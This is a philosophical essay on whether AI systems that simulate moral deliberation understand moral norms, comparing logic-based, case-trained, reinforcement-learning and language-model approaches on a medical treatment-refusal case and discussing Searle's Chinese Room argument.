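# Whether simulated moral deliberation amounts to understanding moral norms

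## The question and the terms needed to ask it

Machine ethics, a field of both philosophy and computer science, studies whether machines can behave in ethically acceptable ways and how engineers might get them to. For most of its history, the field had few working systems to discuss, but language models have changed that. A language model is a neural network that developers train first to predict text and then to answer and act as they want. Given a moral problem, it will list considerations on each side, weigh them and reach a verdict, often a sensible one. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) had leading models write rubrics, which are checklists of what a good moral analysis of a case should cover, and found that these captured 83 to 89 per cent of the considerations in rubrics written by humans.

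Does a system that simulates moral deliberation understand the moral norms it applies, or does it only produce what someone who understood them would produce? Researchers distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them because of the morally relevant considerations. Haas and colleagues, who emphasized this distinction in *Nature* in 2026, warn of a "facsimile problem". *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) summarizes their point as a warning that a model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning while lacking stable commitments underneath.

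### A patient refuses

A doctor recommends an antibiotic to a woman who is ill. It would probably prevent complications, though these are unlikely to be severe. She understands what may happen without it but refuses because her long-held religious beliefs do not permit medication. Should the carer accept her refusal or try again to persuade her?

The case comes from the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson, though their patient is a man. *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* (2009) describes it as a conflict between three duties: to respect the patient's autonomy, to keep her from harm, and to promote her welfare. Each is a prima facie duty, meaning it binds unless another duty outweighs it. The Andersons score each option on each duty from −2, a strong violation, to +2, a strong affirmation. Accepting the refusal gets +2 for autonomy, because the decision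 is fully her own, and −1 for each of the other two duties. Trying again gets −1 for autonomy and +1 for each of the others.

When the figures are added up, trying again scores one and accepting scores zero. Yet according to the Andersons, medical ethicists would say that the doctor should accept. So the ethicists are not just adding up these considerations with equal weight. The Andersons chose this kind of dilemma partly because biomedical ethics has more settled answers than other areas. That also helps with the present question, because when the right answer is more or less agreed, we can concentrate on how a system reaches it.

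Suppose three systems are given this case, and all return the answer that her refusal should be accepted because she is competent and knows the risk. The first is a rulebook program, in which a programmer has written down what to do when a competent patient refuses. The second was trained on past cases and has extracted a pattern from experts' verdicts. The third is a language model. The answer is good, and a thoughtful nurse might have given it in the same words. What would make it true that one of these systems understands the norm?

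A system can reach a good verdict through poor reasoning, so its answer alone won't settle whether it understands the moral norm. *PrinciplismQA* (2025), a test of language models on clinical ethics, found that most of the models it covered did best on autonomy and justice and struggled with beneficence, the duty to promote the patient's welfare. They often put autonomy or fairness ahead of the best medical outcome. Newer models may well not do this. But a model that did would reach the right verdict about this patient even if it took no account of whether she understood her situation. Its mistake would show only with a different patient, such as one who refuses the antibiotic because she has confused it with a drug that once made her sick.

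### Four questions that get run together

About any of the three systems one can ask:

1. Does it *conform* to the norm? That is, does its output match what the norm requires?
2. Does it *follow* the norm? Does it give this output because the norm requires it?
3. Does it *understand* the norm? Does it grasp why overriding her refusal would be wrong, and not only that it would be?
4. Is it *responsible* for what it does? Could anyone properly blame it for getting her case wrong?

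Conforming to a moral norm, following it, understanding it and being responsible for violating it do not always go together. An infusion pump that jams just before delivering a drug the patient has refused conforms, by accident, to the norm that one should respect a competent patient's refusal. A trainee nurse may check the hospital's consent policy every time and follow it exactly without knowing why refusals should count. A surgeon may understand why they count and still operate on a patient who has refused. Responsibility does not always match understanding either. A six-year-old can grasp that hitting is wrong because it hurts people, and still be too young for full blame. A doctor who never bothered to learn about consent is to blame for what she does out of ignorance.

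Definitions in the literature often combine several of these. A moral agent is, roughly, a being that can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. The philosopher Kenneth Himma's definition, quoted in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency* (Behdadi and Munthe, 2020), requires an agent that can choose freely, deliberate about what it ought to do, and understand and apply moral rules correctly in standard cases. On that definition, a machine that lacks free choice is not a moral agent, whether or not it understands the rules. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) shows how much the answer can depend on the definition. It begins with a modest notion of moral competence, the capacity to identify and evaluate morally relevant considerations and judge appropriately in context. It then observes that if the term is reserved for agents capable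 of motivation, responsibility and concern for others, current language models do not qualify, which leaves open whether they have moral competence in the first sense.

In a 2007 article that Behdadi and Munthe discuss, the Andersons grant that moral responsibility requires intentionality and free will in some sense, but deny that doing the right thing requires either. On their view, a machine need only act as the correct action requires and justify the act by citing an acceptable principle "that it is following". They are right to separate doing the right thing from responsibility, but the quoted phrase assumes that the machine is following the principle it cites, which is the point in question. All three systems can cite a principle about competent refusal, but the citation can't establish whether the principle had any part in producing the verdict.

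The question of whether simulated deliberation amounts to understanding a norm is about following and understanding. All three systems gave the right answer, so their conformity is not in dispute. Responsibility is relevant only if somebody can show that understanding depends on it.

### Norms, reasons and minds

A *moral norm* is a standard for what one morally ought or ought not to do. The example here is "respect a competent patient's refusal." A *moral reason* is a consideration that counts morally for or against an action. The woman understands the risk and still says no, which is a moral reason to accept her answer. She may get sicker, which is a moral reason to try again. The fact that her bed is by the window is not a reason for either choice. *Deliberation* is working out what to do by weighing such considerations, as a nurse does when wondering whether to go back in.

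A *simulation* models a process, whereas an *instantiation* is a case of that process. A computer model of a kidney filters no blood, however accurate it is, but a computer model of a pocket calculator does add. We therefore need to know whether deliberation is more like filtering blood or more like adding before we can conclude that a machine that "only simulates" deliberation isn't deliberating.

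The best-known reason for thinking that something is missing is John Searle's thought experiment of a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. It depends on the notion of *intentionality*, the property of being about something, which has no special connection to intending. The note "refuses antibiotic" on the woman's chart is about her refusal only because the staff read it that way, so its intentionality is derived. The nurse's thought that she has refused is about her refusal whether or not anyone interprets it, and most philosophers would call its intentionality original. The philosopher Deborah Johnson, whom Behdadi and Munthe treat as a main opponent of artificial moral agents, holds that computer systems have only the intentionality that their designers put into them. If she is right, the language model's sentence about the patient has only derived intentionality,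 like the note on the chart.

*Functionalism* is the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, no matter what it is made of. Take the nurse's belief that the woman has refused. Hearing her say no causes the belief, and the belief, together with the nurse's aim of respecting her, causes the nurse to put the tablets away. For a functionalist, a state in a machine with the same causes and effects would be the same belief. Writers on artificial moral agency also use "functionalist" for the claim that certain kinds of behaviour and reaction are enough for *moral agency*. One can hold either view without the other.

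"Consciousness" has two relevant senses. *Phenomenal consciousness* is subjective experience. There is something it is like to be in a phenomenally conscious state, such as the woman's dread of another visit from the doctor. *Access consciousness* is information being available to a system's reasoning, memory and control of action, whether or not the system feels anything. The nurse knows of the refusal in this sense when she can report it, remember it on the next shift and act on it. A machine might have information available in that way and feel nothing, and much of the disagreement about moral machines is over whether that would be enough.

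### Where the three systems fall on Moor's scale

Most later writers start from the philosopher James Moor's classification of moral machines. Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) divides them into four kinds. *Ethical-impact agents* are machines whose operation has good or bad consequences, intended or not, such as a digital watch that helps its owner get to appointments on time. *Implicit ethical agents* have ethical considerations built into their design, usually for safety or security. Examples are a cash machine that must pay out the right amount and a cockpit alarm that goes off when the ground is near. *Explicit ethical agents* identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations, and work out reasonable resolutions when principles conflict. *Full ethical agents*, of which normal adult humans are the standard example, do this too and also have consciousness,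 intentionality and free will.

All three systems have ethical impact as soon as a carer acts on their output. The rulebook program is an implicit agent, like a cash machine, if it holds a single instruction to withhold treatment whenever a competent patient refuses. If it has several general principles and a procedure for handling conflicts between them, it is an explicit agent. The system trained on past cases is also explicit if, like the Andersons' system, it has extracted a principle that it applies to new patients. Moor named training a neural network as a possible alternative to writing principles by hand.

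Whether the language model counts as an explicit agent depends on which of Moor's texts one reads. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007), Moor writes that an explicit agent will have general principles, "or at least act as if it had" them, and that the difference between implicit and explicit may sometimes be one of degree. A good language model easily meets this definition, since it handles a wide variety of cases and offers justifications for its recommendations. The 2009 version drops the "as if", so the model qualifies only if something inside it functions as a principle, which its answer about the antibiotic cannot show.

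Moor says that explicit agents act *from* ethical principles and not merely according to them, and he hopes that they will one day act on the basis of moral understanding. Yet he reserves intentionality, the capacity for thoughts to be about something, for full agents. Understanding why it is wrong to override this woman seems to require thoughts *about* her and her refusal. Either explicit agents also have some kind of intentionality, or they do not understand anything.

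Moor argues by analogy with chess that explicit agents do not need consciousness. A chess computer is not conscious, yet it plays well because it receives adequate information and processes it well. The analogy is hard to fault as a defence of moral performance, but it does not extend to understanding, since one can agree that the computer plays superbly and still doubt that it understands chess. Moor also suggested judging a robot's ethical competence mainly by its justifications. If these were as persuasive as those of good human decision-makers, they would establish its competence inductively. This test was demanding in 2009 but is weaker now, because a language model learns from an enormous number of human justifications and can produce persuasive ones whatever led to its verdict.

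Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, objects to the whole scale, arguing that Moor's weaker "agents" are not agents at all. The objection has some force against the watch. If it also holds for the other machines, Moor's scale is still a useful classification of devices by what they do, but calling them "agents" adds nothing.

### Should anyone be asking about the machine's mind?

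Behdadi and Munthe think this whole style of inquiry has stalled. One side, which includes Johnson, says that a moral agent must act from inner states such as beliefs and desires. The other, led by Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders, requires only that the system interact with its surroundings, change its state without immediate outside influence, and adapt how it changes state in response to what happens. Under those conditions, a system that keeps learning from each new patient could be a moral agent, but a program with a fixed rulebook could not, even if the two always gave the same verdicts. Behdadi and Munthe find that the two sides use so many different concepts of moral agency that they are often not discussing the same thing. They also think the demand for phenomenal consciousness is overstated, because most of what people want it for, such as rationality and competence, can be described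 as dispositions to respond in certain ways.

They propose asking how, and how far, such systems ought to take part in practices where people normally assume moral agency and responsibility, instead of asking what moral agency requires and whether machines have it. On the ward, that means asking whether the system's verdict may be final, whether the patient can insist on a human being, and who is responsible if the advice was bad. A hospital has to settle these questions this year and cannot wait for a theory of consciousness. Two managers who disagree about machine minds may well agree on the policy. Another reason to favour the proposal is that a criterion strict enough to exclude every machine may also exclude some humans who ought to be included. Whether to accept that exclusion is an ethical decision that studying machines cannot settle.

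Much of this is right, and it lets us largely set aside responsibility. More of the question about understanding remains than one might expect, because Behdadi and Munthe criticize the concept of moral agency, and one can ask why a system gave its verdict without using that concept. They also concede that it is hard to dismiss the claim that real moral competence requires phenomenal consciousness. Some philosophers they discuss go further, arguing that a robot could match human moral decisions in every case and still not make them for the right reasons. Behdadi and Munthe fairly reply that this denial begs the question unless it has independent support, but their reply does not show that the denial is false.

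Answering the practical questions also requires facts about the system. According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham (UAB), Haas and colleagues hold in their *Nature* paper that proof of moral competence would probably be the best evidence that a model will perform reliably at scale. A hospital that lets the language model advise on refusals is relying on it for future patients, including the one who has confused her drugs and should hear the explanation again. Whether the model would distinguish her from the woman who is clear about what she wants depends on how it arrived at "accept" the first time.

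## How computational models reach a moral verdict

The three systems on the ward can each reach the verdict "accept her refusal" in a different way. The rulebook program proves it, the system trained on past cases compares scores, and the language model predicts the next word. A fourth design, reinforcement learning, uses what it learned from past rewards. For each design, we ask where it stores the norm, whether it represents the competing considerations separately, which changes to the patient's case would change its verdict, and how much of the moral judgment people supplied before it ran.

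### Proving the verdict from a written norm

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation and permission. It adds to ordinary logic an operator, O, which means "it ought to be that". Suppose a programmer wants the rulebook program to respect a competent patient's refusal. If Press(x) means that the carer tries again to persuade patient x, the norm is:

For every patient x: (Competent(x) ∧ Refuses(x)) → O¬Press(x)

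Here ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and the arrow means "if … then". A nurse enters two facts about the woman, w, namely Competent(w) and Refuses(w). The proof is short:

1. Apply the norm to her: (Competent(w) ∧ Refuses(w)) → O¬Press(w).
2. Combine the two facts: Competent(w) ∧ Refuses(w).
3. Infer from 1 and 2: O¬Press(w). The carer ought not to try again.

The program outputs "accept" and can print these lines as its justification. The derivation depends on where the programmer places the obligation operator. If the operator covered the whole conditional, as in O((Competent(x) ∧ Refuses(x)) → ¬Press(x)), step 3 would not follow in standard deontic logic without the odd extra premise that she *ought* to be competent and to refuse.

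The patient who has confused the antibiotic with a drug that once made her sick is competent and refuses it, so the program again proves that the carer ought not to press her, which is the wrong answer. The programmer can fix this by adding a third condition, Informed(x). The program then can't prove that the carer ought not to press her, but it can't prove that the carer ought to press her either. It needs another norm for that, such as PreventsHarm(x) → O Press(x).

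The new norm also applies to the first woman, since the antibiotic would prevent harm to her too. The program now derives both O¬Press(w) and O Press(w). These contradict each other because an axiom of standard deontic logic excludes conflicting obligations, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. To avoid this, the programmer has to rank the norms or add an exception to the second for cases where the first applies. Either repair gives the right verdict for both women. But the programmer has then already settled the conflict between autonomy and welfare, so the program does not weigh the two when it runs.

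In this design, the norm is an identifiable line of code. Each consideration has its own predicate, which can only be true or false, so the program cannot distinguish a mild complication from a fatal one unless the programmer adds more predicates. The verdict depends only on the listed facts, so the program handles only the exceptions somebody foresaw. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone could complete the list, which is the problem of codifiability. People do nearly all the moral work. The nurse who typed Competent(w) had already made one of the hardest judgements in the case. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) objects that logical systems of this kind do not supply the principles needed to guide a machine. That is true, but a logic can only derive conclusions from the principles it is given.

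In *Moral Machines*, Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen call this approach *top-down*. The designer starts from an ethical theory or a set of principles and works out how a program could apply it. The theory need not involve obligation. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes JEREMY, a program that implements Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism. For each person affected by an action, the user estimates the pleasure or displeasure, from +2 to −2, and its likelihood, as 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. JEREMY multiplies the two numbers for each person, adds the results, and recommends the action with the highest total. In the refusal case, the user could enter the woman's annoyance at being asked again, but JEREMY has no field for the fact that she understands what she is refusing.

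In the interview *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*, Allen says the chief attraction of top-down design is that the rules make the ethical commitments explicit and can explain the decision. He also expects abstract principles to conflict with one another and with our intuitions, so any of them might be overridden in a particular case. The next design leaves a learning program to resolve that conflict.

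### Learning a principle from experts' verdicts

Anderson and colleagues built MedEthEx to advise on this kind of refusal. They gave it the duties of non-maleficence (avoiding harm), beneficence and respect for autonomy, with the scores from −2 to +2 described earlier. It learned how the duties combine from ethicists' verdicts, using inductive logic programming, a technique that searches for conditions that hold in every positive example and in no negative one.

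The dilemma has 18 possible cases, because harm and lost benefit each come in three degrees and the refusal is either fully autonomous or less than fully autonomous. The training set had four of them:

- A patient refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs. The carer should accept.
- A patient refuses medicine that would only relieve some symptoms of a virus, because he has heard false rumours about it. The carer should accept, since so little is at stake.
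- A patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, having convinced himself that he has no cancer. The carer should try again.
- A patient refuses simple surgery for a disfiguring growth, and his doctor thinks the refusal comes from depression. The carer should try again.

Swapping the two options in each case gave four negative examples. From these eight, MedEthEx learned a principle that compares the options duty by duty. Write Δ for the first option's score on a duty minus the second option's. The first option is preferable if at least one of these clauses is true:

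1. Δautonomy ≥ 3
2. Δnon-maleficence ≥ −1, Δbeneficence ≥ −3 and Δautonomy ≥ −1
3. Δnon-maleficence ≥ 1 and Δautonomy ≥ −2
4. Δbeneficence ≥ 3 and Δautonomy ≥ −2

The woman who refuses the antibiotic is not in the training set, because her complications are unlikely to be severe. Here is her case with the Andersons' published values:

| | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
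| Accept | −1 | −1 | +2 |
| Try again | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Δ (accept minus try again) | −2 | −2 | +3 |

The autonomy difference satisfies clause 1, so accepting is preferable. In the other direction, the differences are +2, +2 and −3, which satisfy none of the clauses, so the verdict is "accept".

For the patient who has confused her drugs, only the autonomy score for accepting changes. It is now +1, the value for going along with a decision that the carer believes is not fully autonomous. The differences for accepting become −2, −2 and +2, which satisfy no clause. The differences for trying again become +2, +2 and −2, which satisfy clause 3, so the verdict changes to trying again. The man who denies his cancer has the same differences, so MedEthEx cannot distinguish the two patients.

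The principle, as Anderson and colleagues put it, is that a carer should challenge a decision that is less than fully autonomous if there is any violation of non-maleficence or a severe violation of beneficence. Under this principle, the carer should accept the decision in eleven of the 18 cases and try again in the other seven.

No set of positive weights on the duties, equal or unequal, will reproduce the ethicists' verdicts, as two of the training cases show. With the life-saving antibiotic, accepting is ahead by 3 on autonomy and behind by 4 on each of the other two duties. For accepting to win, three times the weight of autonomy must exceed four times the combined weight of the other two. With the cancer patient, trying again is ahead by 2 on each of the others and behind by 2 on autonomy, so their combined weight must exceed the weight of autonomy, which contradicts the first condition.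 The learned principle avoids the problem by using a threshold. Once a refusal counts as fully autonomous, the amount of harm makes no difference, and the duties are weighed against each other only below that point. Many people would call this the right ethics, but it means that in the woman's own case MedEthEx represents harm and benefit and then doesn't use them.

GenEth, its successor, starts with cases rather than a list of duties. An ethicist enters the cases and names the features that matter in each. If two cases have the same features to the same degree but the ethicist wants different verdicts, GenEth detects the contradiction, and the ethicist has to find another feature or a finer difference of degree. GenEth can trace a verdict to the clause that produced it and to the cases behind that clause. When Anderson and Anderson gave five ethicists 28 questions in four domains, the ethicists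 agreed with GenEth on 123 of 140 answers, or 88 per cent. Without the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time, the figure is 95 of 112, or 85 per cent. About 60 per cent of the questions came from training cases, which makes the agreement less impressive. Treatment refusal was the most contested domain.

Wallach and Allen contrast top-down design with *bottom-up* design, in which the designers state no principle and the system learns its dispositions from examples or feedback. MedEthEx is a hybrid, since people supplied the duties and the program learned how they relate. Its norm is a set of four clauses that the program generated and anyone can read.

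People still make many of the moral judgments. Ethicists supplied the verdicts, and the user has to establish whether a refusal is fully autonomous, which requires that the patient understand the situation well enough and be sufficiently free of both outside constraints, such as lack of money, and inner ones, such as pain, irrational fears or values that are likely to change. An interface presents the questions, but the user has to answer them. In this woman's case, the user must judge whether a religious conviction is a settled value or one that might change. That judgment makes the difference between +2 and +1, and so decides the case before the principle is applied.

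*Building an Algorithmic Advisory System for Moral Decision Making* describes a later system that extended the approach to a range of clinical dilemmas. Its designers trained a fuzzy cognitive map, a network of factors that strengthen or weaken one another, on clinical cases. They explain on the project's website, *METHAD*, that they chose the familiar principles of medical ethics partly because these translate well into machine-readable values. That choice makes sense for an engineer, but it is also a moral choice, and it favours values that are easy to score.

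### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its estimates of what each action is worth. One standard method, Q-learning, keeps a number Q(s, a) for every action a in every situation s. It estimates the total reward that will follow from taking that action there. After each step, the agent updates the number:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

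Here r is the reward just received and s′ is the situation that results. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action available in s′. The factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts this value because it lies in the future. The learning rate, α, determines how far the estimate moves.

Suppose designers train a simulated carer with invented patients. All the numbers here are illustrative. The situation is an informed refusal, and the agent currently values accepting at 0.2 and trying again at 0.6, because persuasion has often got tablets taken. The designers give +1 when a patient takes the tablet and −2 when the carer presses someone who has made an informed decision. The agent tries again and this patient gives in, so r is −1. She is now upset, and the best action in that situation is worth 0.4. With α and γ both at 0.5, the update is:

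0.6 + 0.5 × (−1 + 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.6) = −0.1

The agent's value for trying again has dropped from 0.6 to −0.1, below the 0.2 for accepting. The next time it meets an informed refusal and picks the action with the highest value, it will accept the refusal.

The designers encoded the norm in this example as a penalty of −2. If they had rewarded only tablets taken, the same algorithm would have learned to keep pressing. Training leaves the agent with just a pair of numbers, one higher than the other. The agent receives only the total reward of −1, so it cannot tell that this combines a benefit and a larger wrong. Whether it treats the confused patient differently depends on how the designers defined the situations. If "refuses treatment" is a single situation, the agent has one pair of values for both women, and no amount of training will make it treat them differently.

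This kind of learning is *model-free* because the agent has no model of what its actions lead to, only a record of how much reward they have brought. A *model-based* agent learns to predict the results of its actions and can plan by comparing them. Burr and Keeling, in *Building machines that learn and think about morality*, relate the two methods to habitual and deliberative moral reasoning in humans, but warn that the distinctions do not match neatly. The simulated carer is plainly on the habitual side, since it looks up two numbers when the next patient refuses. A model-based version could predict that pressing her will upset her and might end with her taking the tablet, but it would still need a reward function to rank those outcomes.

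The philosopher Julia Haas, who later warned with colleagues of the facsimile problem, proposed in 2020 to model moral cognition using reinforcement learning. She describes an agent in a "gridworld", a simple simulated environment, that learns to trade off profit against fair dealing. The set-up is based on the ultimatum game, a standard experiment in behavioural economics. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing. *Passing the Moral Turing Test* argues that reinforcement learning can help to explain how humans value things morally, and that designers can use the resulting psychology to build systems able to pass a moral version of Turing's test. If Haas is right about the human mind, translating norms into machine form becomes easier, because machines and humans would learn in similar ways.

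That idea is attractive, and it answers the complaint that learned values are too crude to be moral attitudes, since our own moral attitudes might start out as learned values too. The game is a weaker test of fairness than it looks. Suppose there are ten pounds to divide and the other player rejects any offer below four. Offering one pound earns nothing, while offering four earns six. An agent rewarded only with money will learn to offer four, and so may an agent with a separate reward for fairness. Their behaviour will differ only if the case changes, for instance if the other player has to take whatever is offered. Haas's framework allows for the second kind of agent, because multi-objective reinforcement learning can keep separate values for profit and fairness, whereas the simulated carer had only one value.

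Researchers often present reinforcement learning as the bottom-up alternative to written rules. *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* recommends learning partly because top-down constraints based on any one morality are hard to define, but then studies agents that learn from predefined moral rewards. The agents' behaviour emerges from experience, but someone still had to define the rewards. *Learning Machine Morality* (2023) is clearer on this point. It places the methods on a continuum from fully hard-coded to entirely learned, and argues for hybrids that use reinforcement learning to build explicit moral principles into agents. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) provides a benchmark for how well agents that make sequences of decisions align with a hierarchy of moral norms.

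### Predicting the next word

A language model receives the case as ordinary text. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a score for every token that could come next. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. A token with score z has probability e^z divided by the sum of e^z over all possible tokens.

Suppose the model has read the woman's case and written "The carer should". For simplicity, suppose also that it can continue only with "accept", which has a score of 3, or "try", which has a score of 2. These numbers are again invented. "Accept" then has a probability of 73 per cent and "try" 27 per cent. The model picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. If it picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, it will sometimes recommend trying again with the same patient. If we change the text so that she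 has confused her drugs, and this raises the score for "try" by 2, the probabilities swap.

The sentence raises the score because of how the network is trained. The first stage of training adjusts the network's internal weights on a vast amount of text, so that the tokens that actually came next become more probable. That text includes textbooks of medical ethics, court judgments, nurses' forums and novels, and in much of it people treat a mistaken refusal differently from an informed one.

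Then developers train the model on preferred answers. In a common version, human annotators see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. A second model learns to score answers so that the probability of annotators preferring answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(A's score − B's score)). A lead of two points corresponds to a probability of 88 per cent. The developers then use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely. An annotator who prefers "respect her decision" to a lecture on antibiotics pushes the model towards the norm without stating it. She may also have preferred that answer because it was shorter or kinder in tone, and the training data does not include her reason.

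Fine-tuning a language model can be partly top-down. Some developers write down moral principles and have a model judge answers against them, and annotators often work from written guidelines. *Learning Machine Morality* classes fine-tuning as entirely bottom-up because nobody has to state a moral principle, which is too simple for current practice. However, the principles only influence the network's weights, and nothing guarantees that the network will apply them as a logic program applies a formula.

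Leading models now usually write a chain of thought before they answer. For this patient, the chain might state that she is competent, that she knows the risk, that the complications are unlikely to be severe and that her beliefs are long held. The model still produces one token at a time, but each token becomes part of the input for the next, so writing "she knows the risk" can raise the score for "accept". Unlike the other designs, the model can therefore set out considerations that no designer listed and use them in the same case. Developers reinforce this kind of reasoning by rewarding chains that end in correct answers, mostly in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. They have no such check for a moral verdict, such as whether the carer should go back in. A consideration that appears in the chain also may not have affected the verdict.

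A language model's moral norm, if it has one, is spread over billions of weights and is not written out anywhere as a rule such as "respect a competent patient's refusal". The considerations appear separately in the chain of thought, but the network may not keep them separate internally. The people who wrote the training text, the annotators, and whoever wrote the guidelines did the moral work. There were a huge number of them, and most did not know they were doing it. At the bedside, however, the model leaves less of this work to the user than any of the other designs. The user does not have to score the refusal as +1 for autonomy, because the model can work from the sentence about the confused drugs.

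*Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, a paper by Mayo Clinic researchers, tests language models on patient-autonomy cases, which is the obvious way to judge the quality of their verdicts. It is harder to find out which details of a case would change a verdict. MedEthEx has no score for where a patient's bed is, so a bed by the window cannot affect its verdict. A language model processes every word of the case, including any mention of the window, and nothing in its design guarantees that this detail will make no difference.

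## Whether simulating deliberation is deliberating

Logic programs, MedEthEx and language models reach their verdicts in different ways, but all of them are programs running on a computer. John Searle's thought experiment about the man with the Chinese rulebook is meant to show that no computer understands anything merely because it runs the right program. If he is right, none of these systems will understand why a competent patient's refusal counts, whichever one a hospital buys.

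### An operator who cannot read the cases

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) responded to programs from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate it, such a program could answer that he didn't, although the story doesn't say. Searle did not object to "weak AI", the view that such programs are useful tools for studying the mind, but he rejected "strong AI", the view that a computer with the right program literally understands the story.

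Searle imagined himself locked in a room. He knows no Chinese, but people pass him Chinese symbols, and a rulebook in English tells him which symbols to hand back, going only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the symbols he receives are stories and questions about them, and the symbols he returns are answers. He also answers questions about stories in English. To people outside, his answers in both languages are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands only the English. Searle argued that a computer running the rulebook as a program has nothing that he lacks in the room, so it doesn't understand the Chinese stories either.

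Suppose the operator is an experienced nurse who reads only English, and the rulebook covers refusals of treatment. A slip comes in with Chinese characters describing the woman who refuses the antibiotic. The nurse looks up the shapes, follows the instructions through several hundred pages and copies out a reply that means "Accept her refusal, because she is competent and knows the risk." The next slip describes the patient who has confused her drugs. A few characters differ, so the nurse follows instructions on other pages, and this time the reply means "Explain it to her again." Both answers are right, but the nurse does not know that there are any patients. That evening a colleague describes the first woman to her in English. She thinks about the woman's beliefs, the likely complications and whether another visit would amount to bullying, and reaches the same answer, that the carer should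 accept the refusal. It is hard to deny that she deliberated in the evening but not in the room.

The design of the program does not seem to matter, since the nurse could do a language model's arithmetic with a pencil. If the network had a hundred billion weights and used each once per token, she would need over three thousand years per token at one multiplication a second.

In 1984 Searle turned the point into a numbered argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out. In slightly plainer words:

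1. Programs are purely formal. They specify operations on symbols by shape alone.
2. Human minds have contents. Their states are about things.
3. Form by itself neither constitutes content nor suffices for it.
4. Therefore programs by themselves neither constitute minds nor suffice for them.

The room supports premise 3. Many critics object to the move from programs to the computers that run them. Daniel Dennett pointed out that a program lying on a shelf cannot even add. David Chalmers offered a parody: recipes are purely formal, form does not suffice for crumbliness, cakes are crumbly, so nobody can make a cake by following a recipe. In both cases, the result comes from a physical process that the program or recipe organizes. Searle had answered in 1980 that a program contributes only the power to produce the next stage of the symbol manipulation. Any other powers, he argued, belong to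 the particular hardware, and the same program can always run on hardware that lacks them. So the disagreement is over whether organizing causes in the right way can produce content, whatever the causes are made of. Functionalists believe that it can, while the numbered argument assumes that it can't and depends on the room to support that assumption.

### Three replies and where they stand

According to the *systems reply*, the operator understands nothing, but she is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and the whole system may understand. Searle answered that she could memorize everything and walk around the ward answering Chinese slips from memory. No part of the system would then be outside her, and she still would not know what the slips were about. He added that if input, output and a program in between were enough for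 understanding, his stomach would understand things too.

The nurse's failure to understand doesn't show that nothing in her understands. The philosopher David Cole argued that the operator's own beliefs and character have no influence on the Chinese answers. Suppose the nurse is a stern paternalist who would press any patient to take their tablets. She still sends out slips telling the carer to accept the patient's refusal. If anyone is deliberating in Chinese, it isn't her, so her ignorance is poor evidence that nobody is. Cole and the other critics have the stronger argument here, but it shows only that the system might understand. It doesn't answer Searle's complaint that defenders of the systems reply insist, without argument, that the system does understand.

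According to the *robot reply*, the room lacks contact with the world. If the computer had a camera at the bedside and an arm that could put the tablets away, its symbols could come to mean something. Searle answered that the camera would only send the operator more symbols, and that anyone who makes this reply has already conceded that manipulating symbols isn't enough. Jerry Fodor agreed that it isn't enough, but argued that although a person shuffling paper may be the wrong kind of link between a symbol and the world, other kinds are not ruled out. The dispute remains open because there is no agreed theory of which links give a symbol its meaning. Moral words seem harder to link to the world than a word like "tablet", because neither a camera nor human eyes can detect that a refusal deserves respect. But a trainee nurse learns this partly from how the people around her treat refusals,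 which a robot on the ward could also observe.

The *brain-simulator reply* is that a program would understand the case if it copied every nerve firing in the brain of someone who does. Searle responded by imagining water pipes in place of the computer, with an operator opening and closing the valves. He said the pipes would reproduce the formal pattern of the firings but not the brain's power to produce thoughts about things. His opponents imagine replacing the nurse's neurons one at a time with chips that respond in the same way. She goes on accepting informed refusals and explaining why. If the chips lack the brain's special power, at some point she stops meaning anything by what she says, and neither she nor her colleagues can tell when. This is awkward for Searle but does not refute him, since he can accept that she would lose her understanding without anyone noticing. None of the three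 systems on the ward copies a brain, so the reply shows at most that some program could understand, not that any of these does.

Searle began with what the operator knows about herself, but his pipes example relies on our intuition that plumbing understands nothing. Paul and Patricia Churchland compared this to waving a magnet in a dark room, seeing no light, and concluding that light can't be electromagnetic waves. The magnet is moving far too slowly to produce visible light. Our intuition about a nurse who takes three thousand years to produce one token may mislead us in a similar way.

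Searle accepted that machines can think, because he held that brains are machines. He considered it an empirical question whether something with a different chemistry could also have thoughts, but he denied that a program alone could produce them.

### A storm or a sum?

Searle argued that we have no more reason to suppose that simulated understanding understands than that a simulated rainstorm "will leave us all drenched". But a simulated pocket calculator does seem to add. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a principle from Chalmers that distinguishes the two cases. A simulation of X is an X if being an X depends only on the system's functional organization, meaning how its parts affect one another. Addition seems to need only that organization, which is why a clerk and an abacus can both do it, while a storm also needs water.

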